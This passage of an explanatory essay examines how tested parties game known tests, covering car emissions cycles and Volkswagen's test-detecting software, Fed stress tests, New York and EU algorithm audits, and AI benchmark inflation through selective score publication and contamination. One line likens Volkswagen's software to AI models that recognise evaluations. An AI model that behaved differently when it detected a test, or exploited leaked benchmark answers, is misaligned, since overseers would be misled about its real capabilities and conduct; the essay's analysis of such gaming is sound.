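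## Tests whose conditions are known: car emissions and bank stress tests

An honest auditor can still produce a misleading result if the tested party knows exactly how the test will run. European regulators published every detail of the laboratory test behind each car's official fuel consumption. The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. For years it announced the hypothetical recession but kept much of its method secret.

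### A fixed drive on a treadmill

Until 2017, new European car models were tested with the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver drove the car on a treadmill through a set series of speeds and accelerations while instruments captured the exhaust. The laboratory calculated fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from the gases. A separate coasting test measured the car's air resistance.

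A fixed cycle makes results comparable, because every car faces the same conditions in every laboratory. But engineers also know exactly which few minutes of driving count. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019, the working paper of an article published in 2021) describes how carmakers used this knowledge. The rules did not expressly forbid them from submitting modified cars. They removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune the engine to run most efficiently at the speeds in the cycle. The carmakers paid the laboratories, so the laboratories had little reason to object.

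Tuning an engine to the test cycle is narrow optimisation, since a driver who travels at those speeds does save fuel. Taping a car's seams for the test is gaming, because customers don't drive cars with taped seams. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, estimates that test loopholes added 5 percentage points to the gap between test and road results in 2002 and 24 points in 2014. It attributes about 8 points to equipment that was switched off during the test, and only about 3 to technology that worked better in the test than on the road.

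### The gap between laboratory and road

Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap with records from a Dutch fuel card company. Drivers entered their mileage each time they filled up, so the researchers could calculate how much fuel each car really used. The data covered 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers.

gap = (road consumption − official consumption) / official consumption

If a car's official fuel consumption is 4 litres per 100 kilometres but it uses 6 on the road, the gap is 50 per cent.

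European regulators used the test for about a decade before attaching any CO2 limit to it. In those years the gap between official and on-road fuel consumption was fairly stable, between 12 and 20 per cent. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and several countries began to tax cars by their official emissions. Carmakers that left their models unchanged would have faced an average fine of 1,250 euros per car. By 2014 the gap had reached almost 55 per cent. Official consumption had fallen from 6.2 litres for 2006 models to under 4, while on-road consumption had fallen only from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

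Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less carefully than others. That could explain a large gap but not a growing one, unless their habits also changed. The researchers compared older and newer models driven in the same month, which rules out changes in traffic or fuel prices. The gap still rose at every major carmaker, and the overall rise was 34 to 41 percentage points, depending on whether they allowed for the car's age. However, the EU limit applied to all carmakers at once, which left no unregulated carmakers for comparison. The case that regulation caused the rise therefore depends mainly on timing.

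Car buyers may have gained from carmakers' gaming of the tests. Taping seams costs less than designing a better engine, and in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations the savings lowered car prices enough to outweigh the harm to buyers from misleading fuel figures. They put the climate cost at $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014. A regulator therefore can't count on customers to complain when a company games a test meant to protect other people.

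The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the gap in a long series of reports. The latest, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), uses data from a German website where drivers record their own fuel use. On this measure, the gap grew from 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 to 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. This is lower than the Dutch figure, partly because the website covers mostly private cars, which tend to have smaller gaps. Carmakers met the EU's 2015 target two years early, according to the ICCT (2015), but emissions on the road had fallen by less than the official figures suggested.

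### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Carmakers could lower a CO2 figure by preparing the car before the test. Volkswagen went further and programmed diesel cars to recognise the same kind of laboratory test, which also checks for nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs. The software used signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, since a car on a treadmill runs at speed without being steered. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them in ordinary driving.

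The ICCT helped uncover the scandal, as e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* notes. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens passed in a laboratory but emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the limit was achievable in normal driving. American regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software.

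The engineers measured the same pollutant from the same cars and changed only the conditions, which avoided the usual objection that a check test differs in content from the original test. The laboratory could have repeated its own test many times without finding anything wrong.

### Testing on the road

From September 2017 the EU required new car models to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides and fine particles, in addition to a laboratory test. A technician attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for about 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. The rules limit conditions such as temperature, altitude and driving style, but traffic and weather make each trip slightly different. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road test, and the EU later tightened this allowance.

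Diesel cars approved under the road test emitted far less nitrogen oxide in normal driving than earlier diesels. Emission controls now had to work across a wide range of conditions, so the easiest way for a manufacturer to pass was to leave them switched on. Cars could still pollute more outside the range of conditions the test permitted, for example in very cold weather or under hard acceleration.

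In 2017 the EU also introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle, which it used instead of the road test to set official CO2 figures. Díaz and colleagues compared the old and new cycles for cars registered in 2018 and found that the gap between official and real-world emissions was 30 per cent under the old cycle and about 8 per cent under the new one. By 2023 the gap under the new cycle had grown to 12 per cent. This may mean that carmakers had begun to optimise for it, though the gap appeared to stabilise in 2024.

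Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry meters that record their lifetime fuel use. Data from about 8 million cars showed a gap of 18 per cent for those registered in 2021 and 19 per cent for those registered in 2023. These figures are higher than the website's, probably because they include company cars. They don't depend on volunteers to keep records, but they cover only about 30 per cent of the cars registered in those years.

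The largest errors concern plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or an engine. In 2021 they emitted 265 per cent more CO2 on the road than their official figures, and in 2023, 401 per cent more. The official figure depends on an assumption about how far owners drive on battery power:

official CO2 = battery share × CO2 on battery + (1 − battery share) × CO2 on engine

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits nothing on battery power and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. If the rules assume that 85 per cent of the distance is driven on battery power, its official figure is 22.5 grams per kilometre. If the actual share is 25 per cent, it emits 112.5 grams, five times as much. The official figure can therefore be badly wrong even if the laboratory measures both kinds of driving perfectly. Carmakers can benefit from such an assumption without cheating, because selling more plug-in hybrids lowers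 their official average.

These errors have weakened the policy. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions of new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but emissions on the road fell by only 15 per cent. Excluding battery-electric cars, the fall on the road was 1 per cent. EU law requires the European Commission to assess a possible remedy by 2026. If a manufacturer's real emissions rose relative to its official ones, the Commission would adjust its official performance from 2030 to compensate, so the manufacturer would gain nothing by widening the gap. Díaz and colleagues think the meter data would allow these adjustments to start in 2027.

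### How the Federal Reserve tests a bank

The Federal Reserve runs its stress test every year on banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The test is based on a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices by 39 per cent. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock. Banks with large trading or custody businesses (custody means holding securities for clients) must assume that their biggest trading partner defaults.

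The banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans and investments. The Fed then uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose and earn over the next two years or so if the recession happened. In 2026 it did this for 32 banks.

The next step is to track each bank's capital ratio, which is its shareholders' money as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Losses reduce this money. The fall in the ratio determines the bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold in normal times:

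buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year's planned dividends

Suppose a bank's capital starts at 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets and falls to 8.8 per cent at the worst point of the test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6 per cent of those assets. Its buffer is 12 − 8.8 + 0.6 = 3.8 per cent, which is above the 2.5 per cent floor. Every bank must also hold a basic minimum of 4.5 per cent, so this one needs 8.3 per cent, plus a surcharge if it is among the very largest. A bank that drops below its total requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

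The sanction therefore grows with the projected loss. A bank with slightly worse results must hold slightly more capital, so it does not face the sharp incentive that a school faces around a pass mark. But every bank has a reason to reduce its projected losses, whatever their level, because shareholders would usually rather receive the capital as dividends.

Finally, the Fed publishes each bank's results. It first did so in 2009, during the financial crisis, when it tested the 19 largest banks. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, report that observers credit this publication with helping to restore confidence, because investors had not known which banks were in trouble. The government was also ready to supply capital to banks that needed it, so the recovery in confidence can't be attributed to publication alone.

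### When the results became predictable

Glasserman and Tangirala examined four rounds of published stress test results. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses were almost perfectly correlated between the two years, so a reader of the 2013 report could have predicted most of the 2014 report.

The 2014 test used two recession scenarios, but the more severe one added little information beyond the effect of more of the same stress. Each scenario consisted of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have strained banks in quite different ways. Yet a bank's losses on each type of loan in one scenario predicted its losses in the other almost exactly. On average across the 30 banks, a straight line accounted for 96 per cent of the variation within a bank. Bank of America's losses, for example, were a little over 25 per cent higher in the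 severe scenario for all seven types of loan.

Predictable results don't prove that banks were gaming the test. If a bank's business and the Fed's scenario barely change, the bank's result shouldn't change much either. The Fed's models had also become more stable, and banks had become used to the process. The concern is that real crises don't resemble each other so closely, so a test that checks for the same weakness every year can miss a new one.

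Glasserman and Tangirala point out that banks also have reason to adapt to the test, because they gain by avoiding investments to which it assigns high losses and by aligning their own risk assessments with the Fed's. The test is meant to steer banks away from risky investments, but a bank can also move into investments that are just as risky and for which the models project smaller losses. The study does not measure how far banks acted on these incentives.

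Evidence on how much investors learn from the results is mixed. Glasserman and Tangirala found no significant link between the severity of a bank's projected losses and the movement of its share price when the Fed announced them. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), two Fed economists, examined several kinds of asset price and concluded that investors value the results as signals of banks' resilience, as well as for what they imply about future dividends. Both findings can be true if investors foresee most of the result but still learn something from the rest.

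### The dispute over publishing the models

The Fed published its scenarios but for years described its models only in outline, so a bank couldn't calculate its own result in advance. The Fed gave two main reasons for withholding the full equations. First, a bank that had them could look for loans whose risk the models underestimated and buy more of those loans. Second, if every bank adopted the Fed's models in place of its own, they would all share the same blind spots and might all make the same bad investments.

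Banks objected to holding billions of dollars of capital because of calculations they could not check. The Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest banks, argues that results from such models are inherently volatile and could change significantly under different assumptions. If so, a bank's capital requirement depends partly on choices that nobody outside the Fed can examine. Hintze (2026) reports that a 2024 lawsuit complaining of opaque models and volatile results prompted the Fed to change its approach.

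In October 2025 the Fed proposed to disclose the models and invite public comment on them. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said comments would help the Fed correct any deficiencies. While it considered the comments, the Fed kept the banks' existing capital buffers until 2027. The 2026 test therefore did not change any bank's requirement, and it used models that the Federal Reserve (2026) described in June as largely unchanged.

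The case for publishing the Fed's models is stronger than it might seem when the banks being tested are the ones complaining. If a model measured risk perfectly, a bank could lower its projected losses only by becoming safer, so publishing the model would do no harm. Banks can game a model only where it is wrong, and academics and rival banks could help find errors that the Fed's staff have missed.

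However, a bank will object to a model that exaggerates its losses, but it gains by keeping quiet about one that understates them. Comments from banks would therefore correct only the overestimates, and projected losses would drift downwards. The public has an interest in finding the underestimates, but few people have the data or the time.

The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026, by six votes to one according to Kyle Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). Under the final rules, summarised in TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the Fed will invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any major changes to its models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks a year, and the Fed will count whichever produces the larger loss for each bank. This makes preparing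 for one particular shock less useful, which fits Glasserman and Tangirala's suggestion that the Fed use more varied scenarios.

From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. If a bank's results are 3 per cent, 5 per cent and 3 per cent in three successive years, both two-year averages are 4 per cent. The Fed expects its changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total amount of capital. As with averaged school results, a decline takes longer to show, because the requirement for a bank that becomes much riskier will rise by only half of the full increase in the first year.

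Michael Barr, the governor who opposed the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and leave the country relying on one that lacked credibility. The first test under the new rules takes place in 2027, so it is too early to know whether he is right. Even then, a fall in projected losses would not show whether the test had weakened, since banks could have become safer or could have learned the models.

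### What a test can reveal

A regulator can publish what it measures, the limit, the consequences of exceeding it and the results. If it publishes the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, for example, carmakers can design cars to meet it and outsiders can check whether the regulator treats all carmakers alike, but knowing the limit does not help a carmaker fake a reading.

A test loses value if the tested party learns its exact conditions in time to prepare for them. The Fed can partly solve this problem by fixing the date of the balance sheets it will test before it reveals the scenario. A bank can then read every detail but can't rearrange its loans in response. Examiners can also publish old questions, but not if the new ones are close copies, as they were in Texas schools.

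The road test shows that a regulator can publish the range of possible test conditions without fixing the exact ones. A carmaker can read the permitted temperatures and speeds and complain if a tester goes outside them, but preparing for the whole range is close to building a cleaner car. This approach works only if the range is wide and testers use all of it. If they always drove the same easy route on a mild day, the test would soon become another fixed cycle.

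It is harder to decide whether to publish models and scoring methods, because publication can help critics find unfair errors but can also help banks find errors to exploit for profit. A regulator could publish its main model and keep a second one unpublished as a check. The unpublished model should not determine any bank's capital requirement, since the bank could not challenge it, but the regulator could use the results to decide where to investigate. Independent reviewers could examine the unpublished model under a duty of confidentiality.

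Keeping the date or the questions secret does not help if the tested party can recognise the test once it has begun. Volkswagen's software could detect a test without advance notice, and the engineers caught it only because they measured the cars in conditions that the software treated as ordinary driving. Testers have the same problem with AI models that can recognise an evaluation.

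## Yearly algorithm audits already in law: New York City and the EU Digital Services Act

Regulators specify the tests for cars and banks in detail, but two laws that require yearly audits of algorithms leave far more to the audited companies and their auditors. New York City's Local Law 144 has covered automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audit reports in late 2024.

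### The impact ratio

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores CVs, unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and give candidates notice of the tool. The main published result is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines by comparing each group with the one the tool selects most often:

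impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 160 of 400 men (40 per cent) and 90 of 300 women (30 per cent) for interview. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and for men it is 1. The auditor makes the same calculation for each racial or ethnic group.

American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

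The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap between selection rates. Rates of 3 and 4 per cent give 0.75, and so do rates of 60 and 80 per cent, although the second gap affects far more applicants. Nor does the ratio measure how well a tool picks candidates, so one that picked at random would score close to 1 and be useless to the employer. Ratios for small groups are as noisy as the results of small groups of pupils.

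The city's rules specify what to report and which data to use. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability as one of the law's practical problems. They work for an auditing firm that built software for these audits, so they have direct experience but also a commercial interest.

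### When an employer publishes nothing

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters make the real decisions and that the law doesn't apply. The employer doesn't have to get approval for this or announce it.

Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

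Some of the other 373 employers were probably breaking the law, but others may not have used such a tool, may have judged that theirs fell outside the law, or may have posted an audit that the students couldn't find. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so a missing audit is not evidence of a violation. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools' selection rates may have been that similar across groups, but an employer that received a poor result could also have dropped the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it, instead of publishing the audit. Cardiff's weaker schools similarly withheld their exam results.

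The city has done little to find out which employers are breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city's consumer and worker protection department had missed. The department had found one. The 17 are only possible violations because state auditors also have trouble telling from outside whether the law covers a company's tool.

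The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and faulted how the department handled complaints. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcement because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

More inspections would help, but the law could also remove the ambiguity by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement, even if only to declare that it uses no covered tool. A missing statement would then be a clear violation, and inspectors could check any statement they doubted.

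### How a Digital Services Act audit works

The European Commission decides which services must be audited under the Digital Services Act. It designates the platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and publishes the list. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT as a search engine and Roblox and Reddit as platforms, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. A service's first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first audit report should be ready by about December 2027. It will assess whether the service meets the Act's duties, which is different from testing how dangerous the underlying model is.

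Those duties range from handling users' complaints to assessing "systemic risks" every year, such as harm to children or to elections. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, but the Act, as published on Prighter, sets some limits. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises.

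For each duty, the auditor reaches one of these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor suggests improvements |
| Negative | The platform did not comply |
| No conclusion | The auditor could not reach a view and must explain why |

To reach a conclusion, the auditor needs "reasonable" assurance, which the European Commission defines as high but not absolute. The auditor also gives each service an overall opinion, which must be negative if any conclusion is negative.

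A platform that receives anything less than a positive audit report has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out how it will act on them. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. The platform must publish both the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, according to the European Commission. A negative opinion brings no automatic penalty, though according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, supervisors can take it into account. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover.

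### What the first two rounds found

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares that round with the next, which covered 23 services:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
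| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Negative conclusions on individual duties nearly halved, while the share of services with a negative overall opinion barely changed. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it had an interest in showing that the system works. Its percentages for individual duties also exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, so they leave out many of the most disputed duties.

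Google's results show that the overall opinion can give readers little information. EY assessed 352 duties across five Google services in 2025 and found that the company had met 331 of them, or 94 per cent, yet all five services received a negative overall opinion. In its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google objects that this "binary standard" hides how far each service complied.

Google has an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports its claim. Each service had about 70 duties. A service with an independent 98 per cent chance of meeting each one would meet all of them only about 24 per cent of the time. Schools with many groups of pupils faced the same problem under No Child Left Behind.

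The separate conclusions are more informative, though they mix trivial failures with serious ones. Google Shopping failed one duty because it had not summarised its product ratings policy. YouTube failed another because 24 of its 33 sets of terms were unavailable in at least one of the EU's 24 official languages. Google reports it had fixed 18 of its 21 negative findings by the time it responded. Nine of them were problems from the first audit that it corrected during the second audited year, so the audits led to some changes.

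Auditors also used the same labels differently. X's auditor found no breach of any duty on which it reached a conclusion in 2025, but gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's open investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of similar investigations. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, but had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Part of the change may come from how KPMG counted, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the Act and KPMG applied each verdict to every duty within the article.

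### Whose benchmarks the auditors used

Much of the Act depends on words such as "timely", "frequently" and "reasonable", without giving numbers for them. Auditors had to set their own benchmarks or use the platform's. The Commission's rules encouraged the latter by directing auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor itself. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor doubts that benchmark, the correct conclusion is "positive with comments".

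For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports and found that auditors had largely avoided interpreting the law. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. In its Facebook audit, EY copied out the legal text and added Meta's definitions where Meta had them. For example, Facebook had defined "timely" handling of a user's complaint as handling it within 72 hours.

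Holznagel argues that this amounts to auditing a platform against its own reading of the law. American states had similar freedom when they set their own cut scores for proficiency. He accepts that auditors may use a platform's units of measurement, but thinks they must decide for themselves what the law requires. Auditors would then sometimes disagree, as courts do, but he sees this as an advantage because examining the question from several perspectives can help them reach a consensus.

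The platforms' definitions affected what auditors noticed. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that this setting didn't persist on Facebook and Instagram, but EY's reports did not mention the problem or set out what an effective choice would require.

The tests that auditors described were also modest. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY inspected a submission and saw that a confirmation went out. EY didn't report whether it tried different devices, kinds of account or routes through the site. For YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", though the risks of recommendation algorithms are one of the main reasons for the Act.

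Auditors treated the yearly risk assessments in much the same way. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that at least three auditors recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None of the three told its client that a particular feature should have had one. A platform can therefore satisfy such an auditor by improving its documents without changing its product.

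### Duties under investigation

Many auditors reached no conclusion on the duties that regulators were already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook in the first round. Auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen, and an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

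The Act lets auditors explain why they could not reach an opinion, but Holznagel finds nothing in it that explicitly allows them to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not why it gave no opinion. The unaudited duties are also the ones on which outsiders most need a second view.

FTI Consulting, by contrast, audited X in the first round and reached negative conclusions about the platform's management of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating the same subject. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which drew no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

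The timing suggests that X wanted a more lenient auditor, but doesn't prove it. Of the other 18 services, only AliExpress changed auditor between the first two rounds. It had used KPMG in the first round and had FTI by 2026. Its case shows that a change of auditor does not always bring an easier audit. In 2026 FTI wrote that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low".

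*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round before all the 2026 documents were out, but the gaps from earlier rounds clearly remained. KPMG reached no conclusion on how TikTok protects children, and Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the online shop Shein. Both auditors cited open investigations.

### Fines and later rounds

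The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers. The fine did not concern the risk management that FTI had criticised. Albert notes that such decisions rest on the Commission's own findings, and KPMG likewise links the 15 investigations opened by then to answers to the Commission's requests for information. The audits may still have helped, but outsiders can't tell because, as Fabbri (2026) points out in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the Commission keeps its evidence confidential by default.

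Defenders of the system can reply that nobody should expect settled standards in the first few years. Under the rules, auditors are supposed to build on earlier audits and on reports about similar platforms. Regulators and campaigners can also now challenge benchmarks such as Facebook's 72 hours, because the audits that revealed them were published. In 2025 most auditors added a table of conclusions for each duty, which made their reports easier to use.

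Child protection offers the best support for this view. The Commission published guidelines on it in July 2025, and by 2026 most companies were comparing their practices with them. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks, but Pornhub kept its policy. The shared standard also came from the regulator rather than from auditors gradually agreeing on one.

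Other comparisons have become harder. In 2026, Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram into one document, cut the number of pages by 45 per cent, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing and Shein also changed their methods. Most companies' risk assessments grew longer, and Tech Policy Press built an AI search tool to help readers navigate them. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, found no meaningful progress between the first two rounds in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

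The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 per cent could therefore mean that platforms comply better, that they have learned which documents satisfy an auditor, or that auditors have become more lenient. In Gujarat, a second team settled this kind of question by repeating a random share of the measurements. Before anyone could do the same for platform audits, auditors would have to describe their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

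## AI benchmark scores under competitive pressure

Tests of AI models are easier to repeat than platform audits, since many run automatically and anyone with access to the model can rerun them. Developers usually announce a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Customers, investors and journalists compare these scores, so developers have a commercial reason to raise them, even though no law penalises a low score.

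### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

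Publishing the best of several scores overstates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Each score includes some luck, and the version with the highest score has probably had more than its share. For versions of equal quality:

expected best score = true score + c × standard error

The number c grows with the number of versions, from about 0.6 for two to 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the standard error was about 10. With that standard error, the best of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

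In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds a standard error of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the best of ten will score about 22 points above the average version. Only half of that lead is real, and the other half would probably disappear if the developer tested the winner again.

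LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* similarly argues in the site's defence that the lucky part of a model's score fades as new visitors keep voting after its release. LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that any developer may test several versions, and that helping developers find their best model is good. It also objects that the researchers' simulation of larger gains used an arbitrary spread of scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for those gains, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

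The reply is persuasive about a model's score after months of voting, but less so about its ranking in its launch week, when it has few fresh votes. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues want a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and publication of every score. An audit law would need a similar rule if developers could test several versions on the audit beforehand and submit only the best one.

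Private testing also gives developers access to the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. They also trained a model on a mixture that was 70 per cent Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test based on Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks, which looks like narrow optimisation. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so LMArena objects that the experiment does not show how human voters would have responded.

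### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can inflate a score even if nobody meant to cheat.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early check test for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021 that had become a standard measure of reasoning. Researchers at the data company Scale AI commissioned people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any AI model. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

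A lower score on the new problems could have meant they were harder. To rule this out, the researchers gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. On average, people solved 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones. When other people had to spot the one new problem among five, they succeeded 22 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Two AI models that predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

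Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the old test tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But even these models could reason, as Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6 per cent and still solved more than half of the new problems. The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought these models might have learned arithmetic so well that whether they had seen the old questions no longer mattered.

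Contamination was harder to dismiss in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects that became a standard test of programming. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of at least some problems or their solutions, in some cases word for word.

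OpenAI also asked engineers to examine 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently. At least 59 per cent had serious faults. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions that, for example, did not use a function name the description never mentioned. Others tested for features the description did not ask for.

The two defects make high scores hard to interpret. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent. The leading score was already 80.9 per cent. Near that limit, a model can gain points by remembering details it could not have worked out. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used knowledge of a later version of the software.

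OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added, and the effect can be small. Anthropic corrected one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web search test, after finding 11 more problems that the system had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the system still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

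### One model, several scores

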